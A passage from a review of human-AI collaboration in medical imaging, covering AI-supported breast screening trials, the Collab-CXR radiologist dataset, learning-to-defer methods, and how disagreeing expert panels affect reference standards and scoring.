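The adjusted figures show 17.6% more cancers found (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and slightly fewer recalls. The adjustment was necessary, but it changed a marked increase in recalls into a small decrease, so the conclusion about recalls depends heavily on it. When the researchers applied the same method to a placebo intervention, detection differed by only 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so some bias may remain. MASAI is therefore the stronger evidence that AI support increases detection.

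PRAIM shows more about how radiologists and the AI corrected each other. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net warning. They also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and found 20 cancers among them.

The study's often-quoted workload reduction of 56.7% is hypothetical. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. In practice, radiologists read all these mammograms, spending an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the others.

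Detection rose in every group the researchers examined, by 12% among women aged 50 to 59 and 23% among those aged 60 to 69, and by similar amounts for dense and less dense breasts. The margins of error overlap widely, so the true benefit may not differ by age. The researchers report how many cases went to a consensus conference, but this number doesn't measure disagreement, because a case also goes there when both readers are suspicious. They also can't score the AI alone, because it gave no opinion on about 42% of mammograms. They left interval cancers to a follow-up of two to three years.

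### AI alone and newer evidence from 2026

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, comes closer to comparing the team with the AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (margin of error 0% to 9% more), while AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). The two margins overlap. With "AI alone", radiologists still decided at a consensus meeting whether to recall each woman whose mammogram the AI had flagged.

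The same review pooled detection rates from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advised against using the result because the studies tested different arrangements. In the Korean study, for example, a single radiologist read each mammogram with or without AI support.

A prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 went further than MASAI or PRAIM by leaving low-risk mammograms unread. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, so coverage was about two-thirds. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. In PRAIM's hypothetical scenario, leaving a similar share unread would have lowered recalls by 15%. The studies differ in more than their use of automation, but the contrast is a reason to distrust simulated workload and recall figures until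 someone tries the arrangement in practice.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a further test of Google's AI, on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in England. The AI alone had a higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% versus 43.7%) but a slightly lower specificity. The study found no systematic differences between demographic groups. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

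When the researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores had shifted enough that they needed to recalibrate its threshold. Such a shift would be a particular problem for CoDoC, because its deferral ranges are also cut-offs on the AI's score. CoDoC could rely on the AI for cases it should defer to clinicians, even if the AI still ranked women just as well.

The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the NHS has begun recruiting for EDITH, a much larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will last three years and cost £10 million. If the researchers record ethnicity, a trial of that size could allow the comparison between ethnic groups that was not possible in MASAI.

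## Radiologists with and without AI: the Collab-CXR dataset

Collab-CXR contains readings of the same chest X-rays by the same radiologists with and without AI. None of the breast-screening studies collected such paired readings. The dataset also includes the AI's answers, so researchers can compare the AI alone, radiologists alone and the two together. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* as the largest radiology dataset that allows this comparison.

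### Four conditions and three designs

The dataset contains the answers of 227 radiologists on 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. Each case has a frontal X-ray and a clinical history, which may include the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists read cases in four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the history, with AI predictions, and with both. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from Stanford that uses only the X-ray to predict the probability of each of 14 findings.

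Radiologists used sliders to give the probability of each finding on a list of 104. For some findings, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The list is a hierarchy, so a radiologist who gave "airspace opacity" less than a 10% chance did not have to rate pneumonia or the other conditions beneath it.

The researchers ran the experiment in three ways:

| Radiologists | Films each | Procedure |
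|---|---|---|
| 159 from teleradiology companies | 60 | Read 15 films in each condition and never saw a film twice |
| 33 from the VinMec hospitals in Vietnam | 60 | Read every film in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 from teleradiology companies | 50 | Read every film without AI, then again with it; half the films came with the history both times |

Showing each film only once keeps memory from affecting the answers, but it can't show how a radiologist's opinion of a film changes with AI. The Vietnamese sessions can, and the two-week breaks seem to have kept memory from interfering, since radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The 35 radiologists who reread their films with AI had always read them without it first, so their results mix the effect of the AI with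 that of a second look, as in Groh and colleagues' skin experiment.

The radiologists made about 21,000 readings, or roughly 16 per film in each condition. The software also logged clicks, zooming and active reading time. The average film took 167 seconds, with a standard deviation of 156, so a benchmark built on these data could limit each reader's minutes, whereas FiFAR counts every case equally. But the researchers set no time limits, so the data can't show how accuracy changes when a radiologist has to hurry.

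The participants seem to have read about as carefully as they would at work. The team ran the experiment for an economics paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which compared the participants with the radiologists who originally reported the films. On the two main findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and surrounding area, both groups disagreed with the reference standard 19% of the time. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

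### Which patient groups the data can compare

The main data file doesn't list patients' sex or age, but its patient numbers match those of the films and clinical histories that Stanford publishes separately. Many histories begin with the patient's age and sex, as in "68 years of age, Female, chest pain", though some give neither. Agarwal and colleagues used age and sex to check that they had assigned patients to the conditions at random. Neither they nor Moehring and colleagues list race among the patient details, so the published data don't appear to support a comparison by race.

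Even a comparison by sex would be imprecise. About 40% of the patients were women, and each of the two main findings appeared in roughly 15% of films. The AI's sensitivity for one of these findings would therefore be estimated from about 19 women and 29 men. If its true sensitivity were 70% in both groups, a gap of 25 points could still arise by chance. Adding more radiologists would not help, because the number of patients would stay the same.

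### Two reference standards

Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York each read all 324 films with the clinical history. A finding counts as present if their probabilities for it average above 50%. The dataset also includes each specialist's answers, which provide multi-rater labels.

The alternative is a leave-one-out standard. The researchers score each radiologist against the average answer of the other participants who read the same film without AI, so nobody gets credit for agreeing with their own answer.

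The specialists' standard and the leave-one-out standard agree 89% of the time on the two main findings. They differ far more on whether a film is abnormal at all: 19% of the films are abnormal by the specialists' standard, compared with 51% by the leave-one-out standard.

The choice of standard affects how good the AI looks and whether its advice seems to help. The table below is for the two main findings. Its last column shows how much further radiologists' probabilities were from the standard, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's predictions but no clinical history:

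| Reference standard | Share of radiologists the AI outperformed | Change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, present or absent | 78% | +0.3 |
| Specialists, only films with a clear answer | 61% | +0.7 |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.8 |
| Other participants, film only | 48% | +1.9 |

Only the last increase is clearly distinguishable from chance. When Agarwal and colleagues used the specialists' average probability without converting it to a yes or no, AI advice reduced the error by 0.6 points. The average effect of the advice is therefore close to zero, and whether it raises or lowers the error depends on the standard.

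Participants may share reading habits that the specialists don't have, which would make participants look more accurate when judged against their peers' readings. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so it is hard to tell which group is right.

### How radiologists weigh the AI's advice

Agarwal and colleagues investigated why radiologists gained so little from an AI that, by the specialists' standard, was better than most of them. The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its predictions, so they did not ignore it. Readings took about 4% longer with AI, whereas an assistant made them faster in the trial that Hong cited. Access to the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced radiologists' error by 4%.

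The AI's advice made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The average combines these opposite effects.

An ideal reader could not be harmed by extra information on average, because she would give it exactly the weight it deserved. To find out how real radiologists depart from this ideal, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model based on odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

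log(odds with AI) = b · (AI's evidence) + d · log(odds without AI)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the AI gives this prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. For an ideal reader, the weight on the AI's evidence (b) and the weight on her own evidence (d) both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio covers only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The model also fitted best when it assumed that radiologists treat the AI as an independent second opinion, although both read the same X-ray.

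Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of airspace opacity, and the AI predicts 40%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, because only about 15% of films show it. But the prediction is probably based on the same shadow. Suppose that when radiologists estimate 30% and the finding is present, the AI usually predicts more than 40%. Its prediction of 40% is then weak evidence against the finding, with a likelihood ratio of, say, 0.8. The ideal reader would lower her estimate to 26%, while a radiologist who follows the fitted model would raise it to 40%.

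Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's evidence pointed in opposite directions in this way in 22.5% of readings, where the AI's advice increased radiologists' error by about four points. In another 25%, treating the AI as independent led radiologists to react in the right direction and not too strongly, and the advice reduced their error by almost ten points.

The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists underweight the AI. After the researchers corrected radiologists' probabilities for over- and underconfidence, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the two weights were nearly equal. The model that treats the AI as independent still fitted best. But the researchers did not preregister this modelling, and it assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that she and the AI both saw.

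They then looked for the best way to assign cases, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, an unassisted radiologist or an assisted radiologist. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists were ideal readers, AI-assisted radiologists would have a much larger role.

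Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, also found that, on average, combinations did not outperform the better of the human or the AI alone. Collab-CXR suggests this may be partly because people double-count evidence that both they and the AI have seen. Useful combinations are still worth looking for, because the AI's advice helped on some films in Collab-CXR, and a system that could identify those films would show the advice only for them.

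### Which radiologists gain

A hospital might also choose which radiologists receive AI advice. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict who would benefit. They analysed 140 of the radiologists and 15 findings, measuring error as the difference in percentage points between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average.

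AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better, while their unassisted errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specializing in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict who gained, either separately or together. The measure of experience may be unreliable. Yu and colleagues give a median of six years, whereas Moehring and colleagues give an average of 22 for the full dataset, a gap that seems too large for a few very senior participants alone to explain.

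Skill was a poor predictor too, but a simple analysis would have suggested otherwise. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with a true average error of 10 points, and AI advice has no effect on either. By luck, Dr A gets easier films than Dr B when reading without AI:

| | Dr A | Dr B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error without AI | 8 | 12 |
| Measured error with AI | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent benefit of AI | −2 | +2 |

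Dr B looks like a weaker radiologist whom AI has helped, and Dr A like a stronger one whom it has harmed. The same luck enters both the measure of skill and the measure of benefit. If V is the variance of that luck, the slope of a line relating benefit to unassisted error will be, on average,

(covariance of true benefit and true error + V) / (variance of true error + V)

When AI has no effect, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive. It would be 0.5 if luck varied as much as skill.

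Yu and colleagues avoided this with split sampling, measuring a radiologist's benefit on one unassisted film at a time and her skill on all her other unassisted films. An easy film can then affect only one measure, which removes V from the numerator. V remains in the denominator, where it biases the slope towards zero, so they corrected for that separately.

Without split sampling, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to bring 0.36 points of benefit (P < 0.001), but the slope was no longer statistically significant once split sampling was used. Unassisted error may still be modestly linked to benefit, but the main reason to believe in a strong link is gone. The better radiologists were still better when everyone had AI. Tests of whether deferral or advice helps weaker readers more also need split sampling.

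Martin found a more promising predictor in a 2026 replication, which Agarwal and colleagues cite. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI. A hospital could measure this with a short test before deciding who should see the AI's predictions.

### When the AI is wrong

The AI's own error was a better guide to its effect than anything about the radiologist. Yu and colleagues grouped the answers by how far the AI's prediction was from the specialists' average:

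| Size of the AI's error | Effect when the AI's probability was too low | Effect when it was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 2.5 points better | 0.4 points better |
| 20–40 points | 2.7 points better | 2.9 points worse |
| 40–60 points | 2.1 points better | 5.0 points worse |
| 60–80 points | 3.6 points worse | 7.0 points worse |
| Over 80 points | No cases | 16.8 points worse |

The largest harm was measured on only 371 answers, and the 3.6-point harm could be due to chance. But the harm from overestimates grows steadily as they get larger, which suggests that radiologists often fail to notice when the AI is badly wrong.

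Surprisingly, the AI helped even when its estimate was up to 60 points too low. This may be because radiologists' own estimates were too high. They gave the two main findings an average probability of 23%, but by the specialists' standard these were present in only 15% of cases. A low prediction from the AI would often have moved their estimates in the right direction.

Because the experiment assigned AI advice at random, the harm on these films is probably real. Its cause is less certain, since the AI may make its worst errors on films that are also confusing in other ways. Yu and colleagues suggest showing radiologists artificial predictions to separate the effect of the AI's errors from the effect of the films themselves. The pattern also varied between findings, and for pneumonia and consolidation, worse predictions went with greater benefit.

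The table suggests that if a deferral system sends radiologists the films that are hardest for the AI, and shows the AI's predictions alongside them, it may be giving advice where that advice does the most harm.

### Deferral with and without guidance

Sun and colleagues used Collab-CXR to test whether a rejector could learn when to show the AI's prediction. Ordinary deferral between the AI and an unassisted radiologist reached 92.0%, and adding the assisted radiologist as a third option raised this to 97.5% (see the opening section).

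The new element in Sun and colleagues' study is a trained rejector that can choose between real assisted and unassisted reads. They call the study the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images with human readers' answers. That claim is too broad, because Mozannar and colleagues, Dvijotham and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues had already used real clinicians' answers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had already divided these readings among the three options in a working-paper version of their study, and concluded that cases should go to radiologists or to the AI but rarely to assisted radiologists.

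#### One composite radiologist

Sun and colleagues built their composite reader, or "meta-expert", by pooling the available answers for each finding on each film. They made one version for unassisted reads and one for assisted reads. Each radiologist read only some of the films, which left too little data to learn individual radiologists' strengths. Two radiologists with 60 randomly chosen films each would share only about 11, and one or two of those would show a given main finding.

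Pooling removes the disagreement that hospitals face. If six of ten radiologists think a finding is likely and four think it unlikely, the composite can give the same answer as if all ten agreed. A real patient gets one radiologist, so has a 40% chance of getting the other answer. The composite also has no shifts or reading limits, so the test can't include a capacity constraint. A method that estimates missing answers, such as Nguyen and colleagues', might let the test keep the radiologists separate.

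#### A router that sees only the name of the finding

The rejector given only the name of the finding also scored 97.5%. It can only learn a fixed choice of who decides on each finding, such as the AI for fractures and an assisted radiologist for pneumonia. It can't separate easy films from hard ones, which is the purpose of deferral.

A fixed list can be useful, but it is hard to see how it could produce this result. The invented accuracies below show what one would expect if advice moves radiologists part of the way towards the AI:

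| Finding | AI | Unassisted radiologist | Assisted radiologist | Best of AI and unassisted | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 96% | 88% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Pneumonia | 88% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 92% | 92% | 92% | 96% | 96% |

Here ordinary deferral captures the whole gain because the third option, the assisted radiologist, is never the best choice. Sun and colleagues found that the third option does add a gain. For a fixed list to gain 5.5 points from it, assisted radiologists would have to be far more accurate than both the AI and unassisted radiologists on several findings, and far less accurate on others to keep their average at 92.3%.

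Their other experiments make this less likely. They repeated the test on two larger datasets that had no assisted reads, simulating the AI and the assisted radiologist with the aim of matching the pattern in Collab-CXR. There, the assisted radiologist's accuracy fell between that of the AI and the unassisted radiologist in all but 7–14% of cases. If the same is true of the 14 findings in Collab-CXR, the assisted radiologist could be the best choice on only one or two of them, and the gains on those would have to total 77 points (5.5 × 14).

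Sun and colleagues suspect that ordinary deferral failed because the rejector overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset. A network that sees whole films could overfit in this way, but a rule that chooses between two readers for each of 14 findings has little room to do so. The 97.5% therefore needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. Because Collab-CXR is public, a researcher could start by calculating the accuracy of each of the three options on each finding, which would show the highest accuracy any fixed list could achieve.

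Such a check would also need to establish which reference standard and which AI Sun and colleagues used. They don't state the reference standard, and they call the AI CheXbert, which is a program that extracts findings from the text of radiologists' reports. The dataset has a separate column for CheXbert's labels. They describe the AI's output as probabilities, which fits CheXpert, so they may simply have written the wrong name.

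#### Accuracy when most findings are absent

Accuracy is also a poor measure for these data. Across 13 of the findings that the AI scores, only 4.3% of answers are "present" under the specialists' standard. A program that always answered "absent" would be right 95.7% of the time, whereas the radiologists in the experiment were right about 91% of the time. Including the two most common labels, "abnormal" and "support devices", would lower the program's accuracy to roughly 94%. That would still be higher than the accuracy of the AI, the unassisted composite and the assisted composite in Sun and colleagues' test, if that test used the same standard.

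Consider 1,000 answers, of which 43 should be "present". The split of the reader's errors is invented:

| | Missed findings | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 43 | 0 | 95.7% | 430 |
| Radiologist | 13 | 73 | 91.4% | 203 |

Accuracy favours the program that never finds disease. A rejector trained to maximize accuracy could therefore improve its score by choosing, for each finding, whichever reader most often marks it absent. To rule this out, a benchmark would have to report sensitivity and false alarms for each finding, or give misses more weight.

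A fixed list would not save much reading either. If it deferred the same share of decisions as Sun and colleagues' best system, a radiologist would still have to read every film for about five of the 14 findings.

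## Test labels from experts who disagree: LECOMH and the dermatology studies

In Collab-CXR, the AI's measured performance depended on which experts supplied the reference standard. A benchmark can use experts' opinions both as answers from fallible teammates whom the system may consult and as the reference standard for judging who was right. The system can respond to a teammate's fallibility by asking someone else, but it cannot replace a doubtful reference standard.

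### Learning from several fallible labels

*Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents LECOMH, a method for the common situation in which a hospital has several expert opinions on each image but no confirmed diagnosis. The AI gives an answer for every image, and the system decides whether to add answers from one, two or three experts.

LECOMH has no correct labels to train on, so it starts by building a consensus label for each image. The researchers first train a classifier on one randomly chosen expert's label per image, using techniques that tolerate wrong labels. An existing program called CROWDLAB then takes a weighted vote of the experts and the classifier, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more reliable. Suppose two pathologists call a piece of colon tissue an adenoma (a benign growth), one calls it cancer, and the classifier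 gives cancer a probability of 95% and adenoma 5%. If each pathologist has a weight of 0.2 and the classifier 0.4, adenoma gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.42 and cancer gets 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.58. The consensus label is cancer, even though two of the three pathologists chose adenoma. LECOMH trains only on images whose consensus label has a confidence score above 0.5.

The weighted vote helps most when the labels are poor. On everyday photographs with simulated labellers who were wrong half the time, a majority vote gave the right label for 69% of the training images and CROWDLAB for 98%. On medical images labelled by experts, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other.

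Two further networks then learn together. One assigns a probability to each option, from the AI alone to the AI with three experts, and the other merges the chosen answers. For each image they minimize

ℓ(consensus label, final answer) + λ · (p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃)

where ℓ is the loss from a wrong answer and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of consulting one, two or three experts. The bracket is the expected number of expert answers, so each answer costs one unit. With probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.45, the cost is 0.04 + 0.06 + 1.35 = 1.45. A higher λ makes the system consult fewer people, which raises coverage and tends to lower accuracy.

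The researchers also built benchmarks with several labels per image in the test set as well as in training. For one, they used the 6,160 colon images that later appeared in Nguyen and colleagues' workload test. The original test set contained only images on which all three pathologists agreed, so they reshuffled the data until 449 of the 1,435 test images were two-to-one splits. Another uses 4,374 chest X-rays with about three labels each. The table shows accuracy on the medical images:

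| | Colon tissue | Airspace opacity | Nodule or mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 82.4% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| One expert, on average | 92.5% | 88.2% | 89.6% |
| Majority vote of three experts | 99.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| LECOMH at 50% coverage | 99.6% | 94.6% | 94.2% |

LECOMH did better than the AI or a single expert, and about as well as a vote of all three experts, while leaving half the images to the AI. That coverage figure doesn't show how many experts read the other half. If all three read every image in that half, a set of 100 images would need 150 expert reads, which is half as many as a full vote needs but more than the 100 needed if one pathologist read each image.

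The colon result is also easier to achieve than it looks. As in the workload test, the reference is the three pathologists' own majority vote, so consulting all of them practically reveals the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the X-ray reference in the same way, but if that were the whole procedure, a vote of the three experts would score 100%. It scores 94%, so those labels must also depend on something else.

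The printed examples also make it unclear whether the system simply takes the likeliest option. In all six colon images, that option was the AI alone. The AI was wrong on three of them, and its wrong answers should have stood, yet the final answer was the pathologists' majority answer each time. The method includes a random draw that could explain this, but chance would then partly decide how many people read a patient's slide.

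### Choosing among known experts and new ones

LECOMH and its successor LECODU both pick experts at random, but LECODU can also defer to people alone. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that chooses experts individually. With three pathologists, it has seven options: the AI alone, any one pathologist alone, or the AI with any one pathologist.

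They also let the user set a target for coverage, ε. During training, the system pays a penalty of

β · [max(0, ε − average probability of choosing the AI alone)]²

If the target is 60% and the average is 45%, the squared term is 0.15² = 0.0225. Once the average reaches 60%, the penalty disappears. The weight β grows during training, so the system first learns to classify well and then moves towards the target.

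The usual alternative is to train a system once, sort the test cases by its deferral score, and move the cut-off to obtain each level of coverage. With this method, a clinic would need all its cases before deciding on any of them. The researchers also found that the same method produced different accuracy-coverage curves when they trained it for different targets, so anyone reporting a single curve could choose the most favorable one.

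The area under the new method's curve was 88.9% on the colon images, compared with 87.9% for the best rival, and 91.5% on airspace opacity, compared with 90.1%. But the method doesn't limit any one expert's workload, and the researchers attribute its success on the colon images partly to its identifying the most accurate pathologist. It also needs roughly balanced training data, which screening can't provide because disease is rare.

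A newly hired pathologist has no past answers for a system to learn from. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) sorts the experts in the training data into profiles by the mistakes they tend to make, such as confusing two particular classes, and trains a separate model to work with each profile. A newcomer labels a small set of images with known answers (80 for the colon data), and the system assigns the closest profile. It then pairs the newcomer with the AI only if the AI was more accurate on those images, because pairing a near-perfect expert with a weaker AI can reduce accuracy. One of the three pathologists scored 99.6% alone and 99.3% with the AI.

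Pitawela and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 85.8% to 98.8% for the two pathologists whom the system accepted. They also report that the system corrected 96.8% of the pathologists' wrong answers and changed 4.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Starting from 85.8%, those rates would give an accuracy of about 95.7%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The pathologists weren't really new either, because the dataset has only three and the researchers built the profiles from the same three. For the test, they simulated each pathologist's answers from an estimated error rate for each type of tissue. These simulated errors don't depend on how hard a slide is, so an AI can correct them more easily than real errors. The experiments on everyday photographs did hold out new people for the test, but simulated their answers in the same way.

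### What a vote does to an expert's score

A hospital that wants to profile a newcomer needs images with known answers, and often it can get them only by asking other experts. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when the experts' majority vote is used as the reference. If a share p of experts gives the majority answer on a film, another expert with similar training should give it with probability p. Her expected accuracy is therefore p, however skilled she is. On films where panels split three to two, she can expect to score 60%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The probability that she gets at least 80 out of 100 such films right is about one in 60,000.

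They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled to form the reference. Three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models read the same films. Accuracy for two of the findings was as follows:

| Panel members who agreed | Enlarged heart: radiologists | Enlarged heart: Gemini 3 | Support devices: radiologists | Support devices: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
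| 3 of 5 | 66% | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 79% | 72% | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 98% | 91% | 98% | 72% |

For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists led the model by 26 points when the panel was unanimous and by 5 when it was split. A test made up only of films that split the panel would have made the model look nearly as good as a radiologist. The argument holds only when the reference answer is a vote, because an expert judged against a biopsy can do better than the panel's level of agreement.

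### A distribution in place of one answer

Dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, gave each diagnosis a weight of one divided by its rank. Suppose three dermatologists look at a rash:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist 1 | Eczema | Psoriasis |
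| Dermatologist 2 | Eczema | Ringworm |
| Dermatologist 3 | Psoriasis | Eczema |

Eczema gets 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 points out of 4.5, or 56%. Psoriasis gets 33% and ringworm 11%. Ordinary scoring then treats eczema as the only correct answer.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the whole distribution and treats the shares as uncertain, since three different dermatologists might have put psoriasis first. Its method draws many plausible sets of shares from the panel's answers, scores the AI against each set and averages the results. If eczema ranks first in 70% of the draws and psoriasis in 30%, an AI that answers "eczema" scores 0.7 for this case, not 1. The variation between draws also gives a margin of error for the AI's accuracy. If two models have similar scores, their order may change from one draw to the next, in which case the apparent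 winner leads only because of the choice of panel. Elangovan and colleagues cite this work for its finding that ignoring uncertainty makes dermatology models look better than they are.

A simpler approach takes the panel's shares as given and builds them into the metric. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, set out a soft version of the AUC. Sort the films from the AI's highest score to its lowest, and let pᵢ be the share of experts who see the disease on film i. Then

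soft AUC = Σ pⱼ · (1 − pᵢ) / (n⁺ · n⁻)

where the sum covers every pair in which film j ranks above film i, n⁺ is the total of the p values and n⁻ is the total of the 1 − p values. If every p is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary AUC.

Take four films on which five, three, two and none of five radiologists see pneumonia, so the p values are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Both totals are 2. A model that ranks the films in that order gets

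(1×0.4 + 1×0.6 + 1×1 + 0.6×0.6 + 0.6×1 + 0.4×1) / 4 = 3.36 / 4 = 0.84

Two other models each swap one pair of neighbours:

| Votes for pneumonia, from highest AI score to lowest | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Model B: 3, 5, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Model C: 5, 2, 3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The ordinary AUC puts model B ahead of model C, and the soft AUC reverses them. Model B ranks a doubtful pneumonia above an unmistakable one, which costs nothing under majority labels. Model C's only fault is to swap two films on which the radiologists were almost evenly divided. Even model A can't reach 1, because a contested film is partly a positive and partly a negative. (The paper also gives a form of the sum that pairs each film with itself. This would add 0.12 to all three soft scores without changing their order.)

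Lionetti and colleagues compared four standard image networks on skin lesion images and chest X-rays and found that soft scoring often changed which one ranked first. Rankings based on soft scores were also more stable when they resampled the experts' labels. However, with only four networks, a small change in scores can easily change the order, and the skin images were labelled by students, not dermatologists. Soft scoring is quick to calculate and needs only the individual labels, so a benchmark can report it beside the ordinary score. Using it can also reverse the conclusion about whether deferral helps.

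Elangovan and colleagues doubt that soft scoring solves the problem. When experts split evenly on a film, both answers earn the same score, so the score can't reflect skill. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This seems more informative for comparing an AI with clinicians, because a single average can hide a large gap between them on the clear cases. It requires enough cases at each level, however, and a panel of three can distinguish only a few levels.

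### Whom to trust on hard cases

Rikhye and colleagues report their results in this way. They tested a Google model on skin cases that other doctors had referred to Stanford's dermatologists for an online opinion. An answer counted as correct if the panel's leading diagnosis was among the first three diagnoses given:

| Panel of three dermatologists | Clinic photos: dermatologist | Clinic photos: AI | Patients' own photos: dermatologist | Patients' own photos: AI |
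|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 91.5% | 81.6% | 94.9% | 72.2% |
| Two agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 87.3% | 75.7% |
| None agreed | 61.6% | 63.0% | 72.9% | 61.6% |

In clinic photographs, the Stanford dermatologist outperformed the AI by ten points when the panel was unanimous but did no better than the AI when it was split. A rejector trained on these labels could learn the odd policy of sending her the unanimous cases and leaving all the contested ones to the AI. Under the deferral rule with a penalty of 0.05 for her time, only the unanimous cases justify deferral, because she saves about 0.10 errors per case on them.

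That would be a mistake if the tie comes from the reference diagnoses. When three dermatologists give three different answers, the panel's leading diagnosis is partly arbitrary, so a better dermatologist has little chance to score higher. Another reason for caution is that the dermatologists led at every level of agreement on the patients' own photographs, although the margins of error overlapped when the panel was split. The table therefore isn't enough to decide who should handle the contested cases. A hospital would need biopsies or follow-up for a sample of them.

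Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network on images of skin lesions. Most of the lesion diagnoses they could trace had been confirmed under the microscope. All of the networks misclassified the same 823 images, whereas random errors would have produced at most about three such images. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They were right 29.6% of the time on the images the networks had misclassified and 66.2% of the time on the rest. They also agreed with each other less on the misclassified images, with a kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.46.

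So some cases are hard for everyone, and a vote's flaws as a reference are not the whole explanation. Dermatologists will be less accurate than usual when correcting an AI's mistakes, though the comparison exaggerates the drop because the control images were unusually easy. Nor does it show that the AI should keep such cases. Cino and colleagues chose cases that the networks always got wrong, so a dermatologist who is right 30% of the time still does better on them. In practice, a hospital doesn't know in advance which of the AI's answers are wrong.

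In some hard cases, neither the AI nor the dermatologist has enough information. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose properly. A sharper photograph or a biopsy would help these patients more than choosing between the AI and a dermatologist, but deferral benchmarks rarely include the option to request one.

### When physicians disagree about an AI's written answer

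Missing information also contributes to disagreement about language models' answers. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI health advice, physicians judge whether an answer meets a stated criterion, such as referring an emergency to urgent care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each consisting of one conversation, one AI answer and one criterion.

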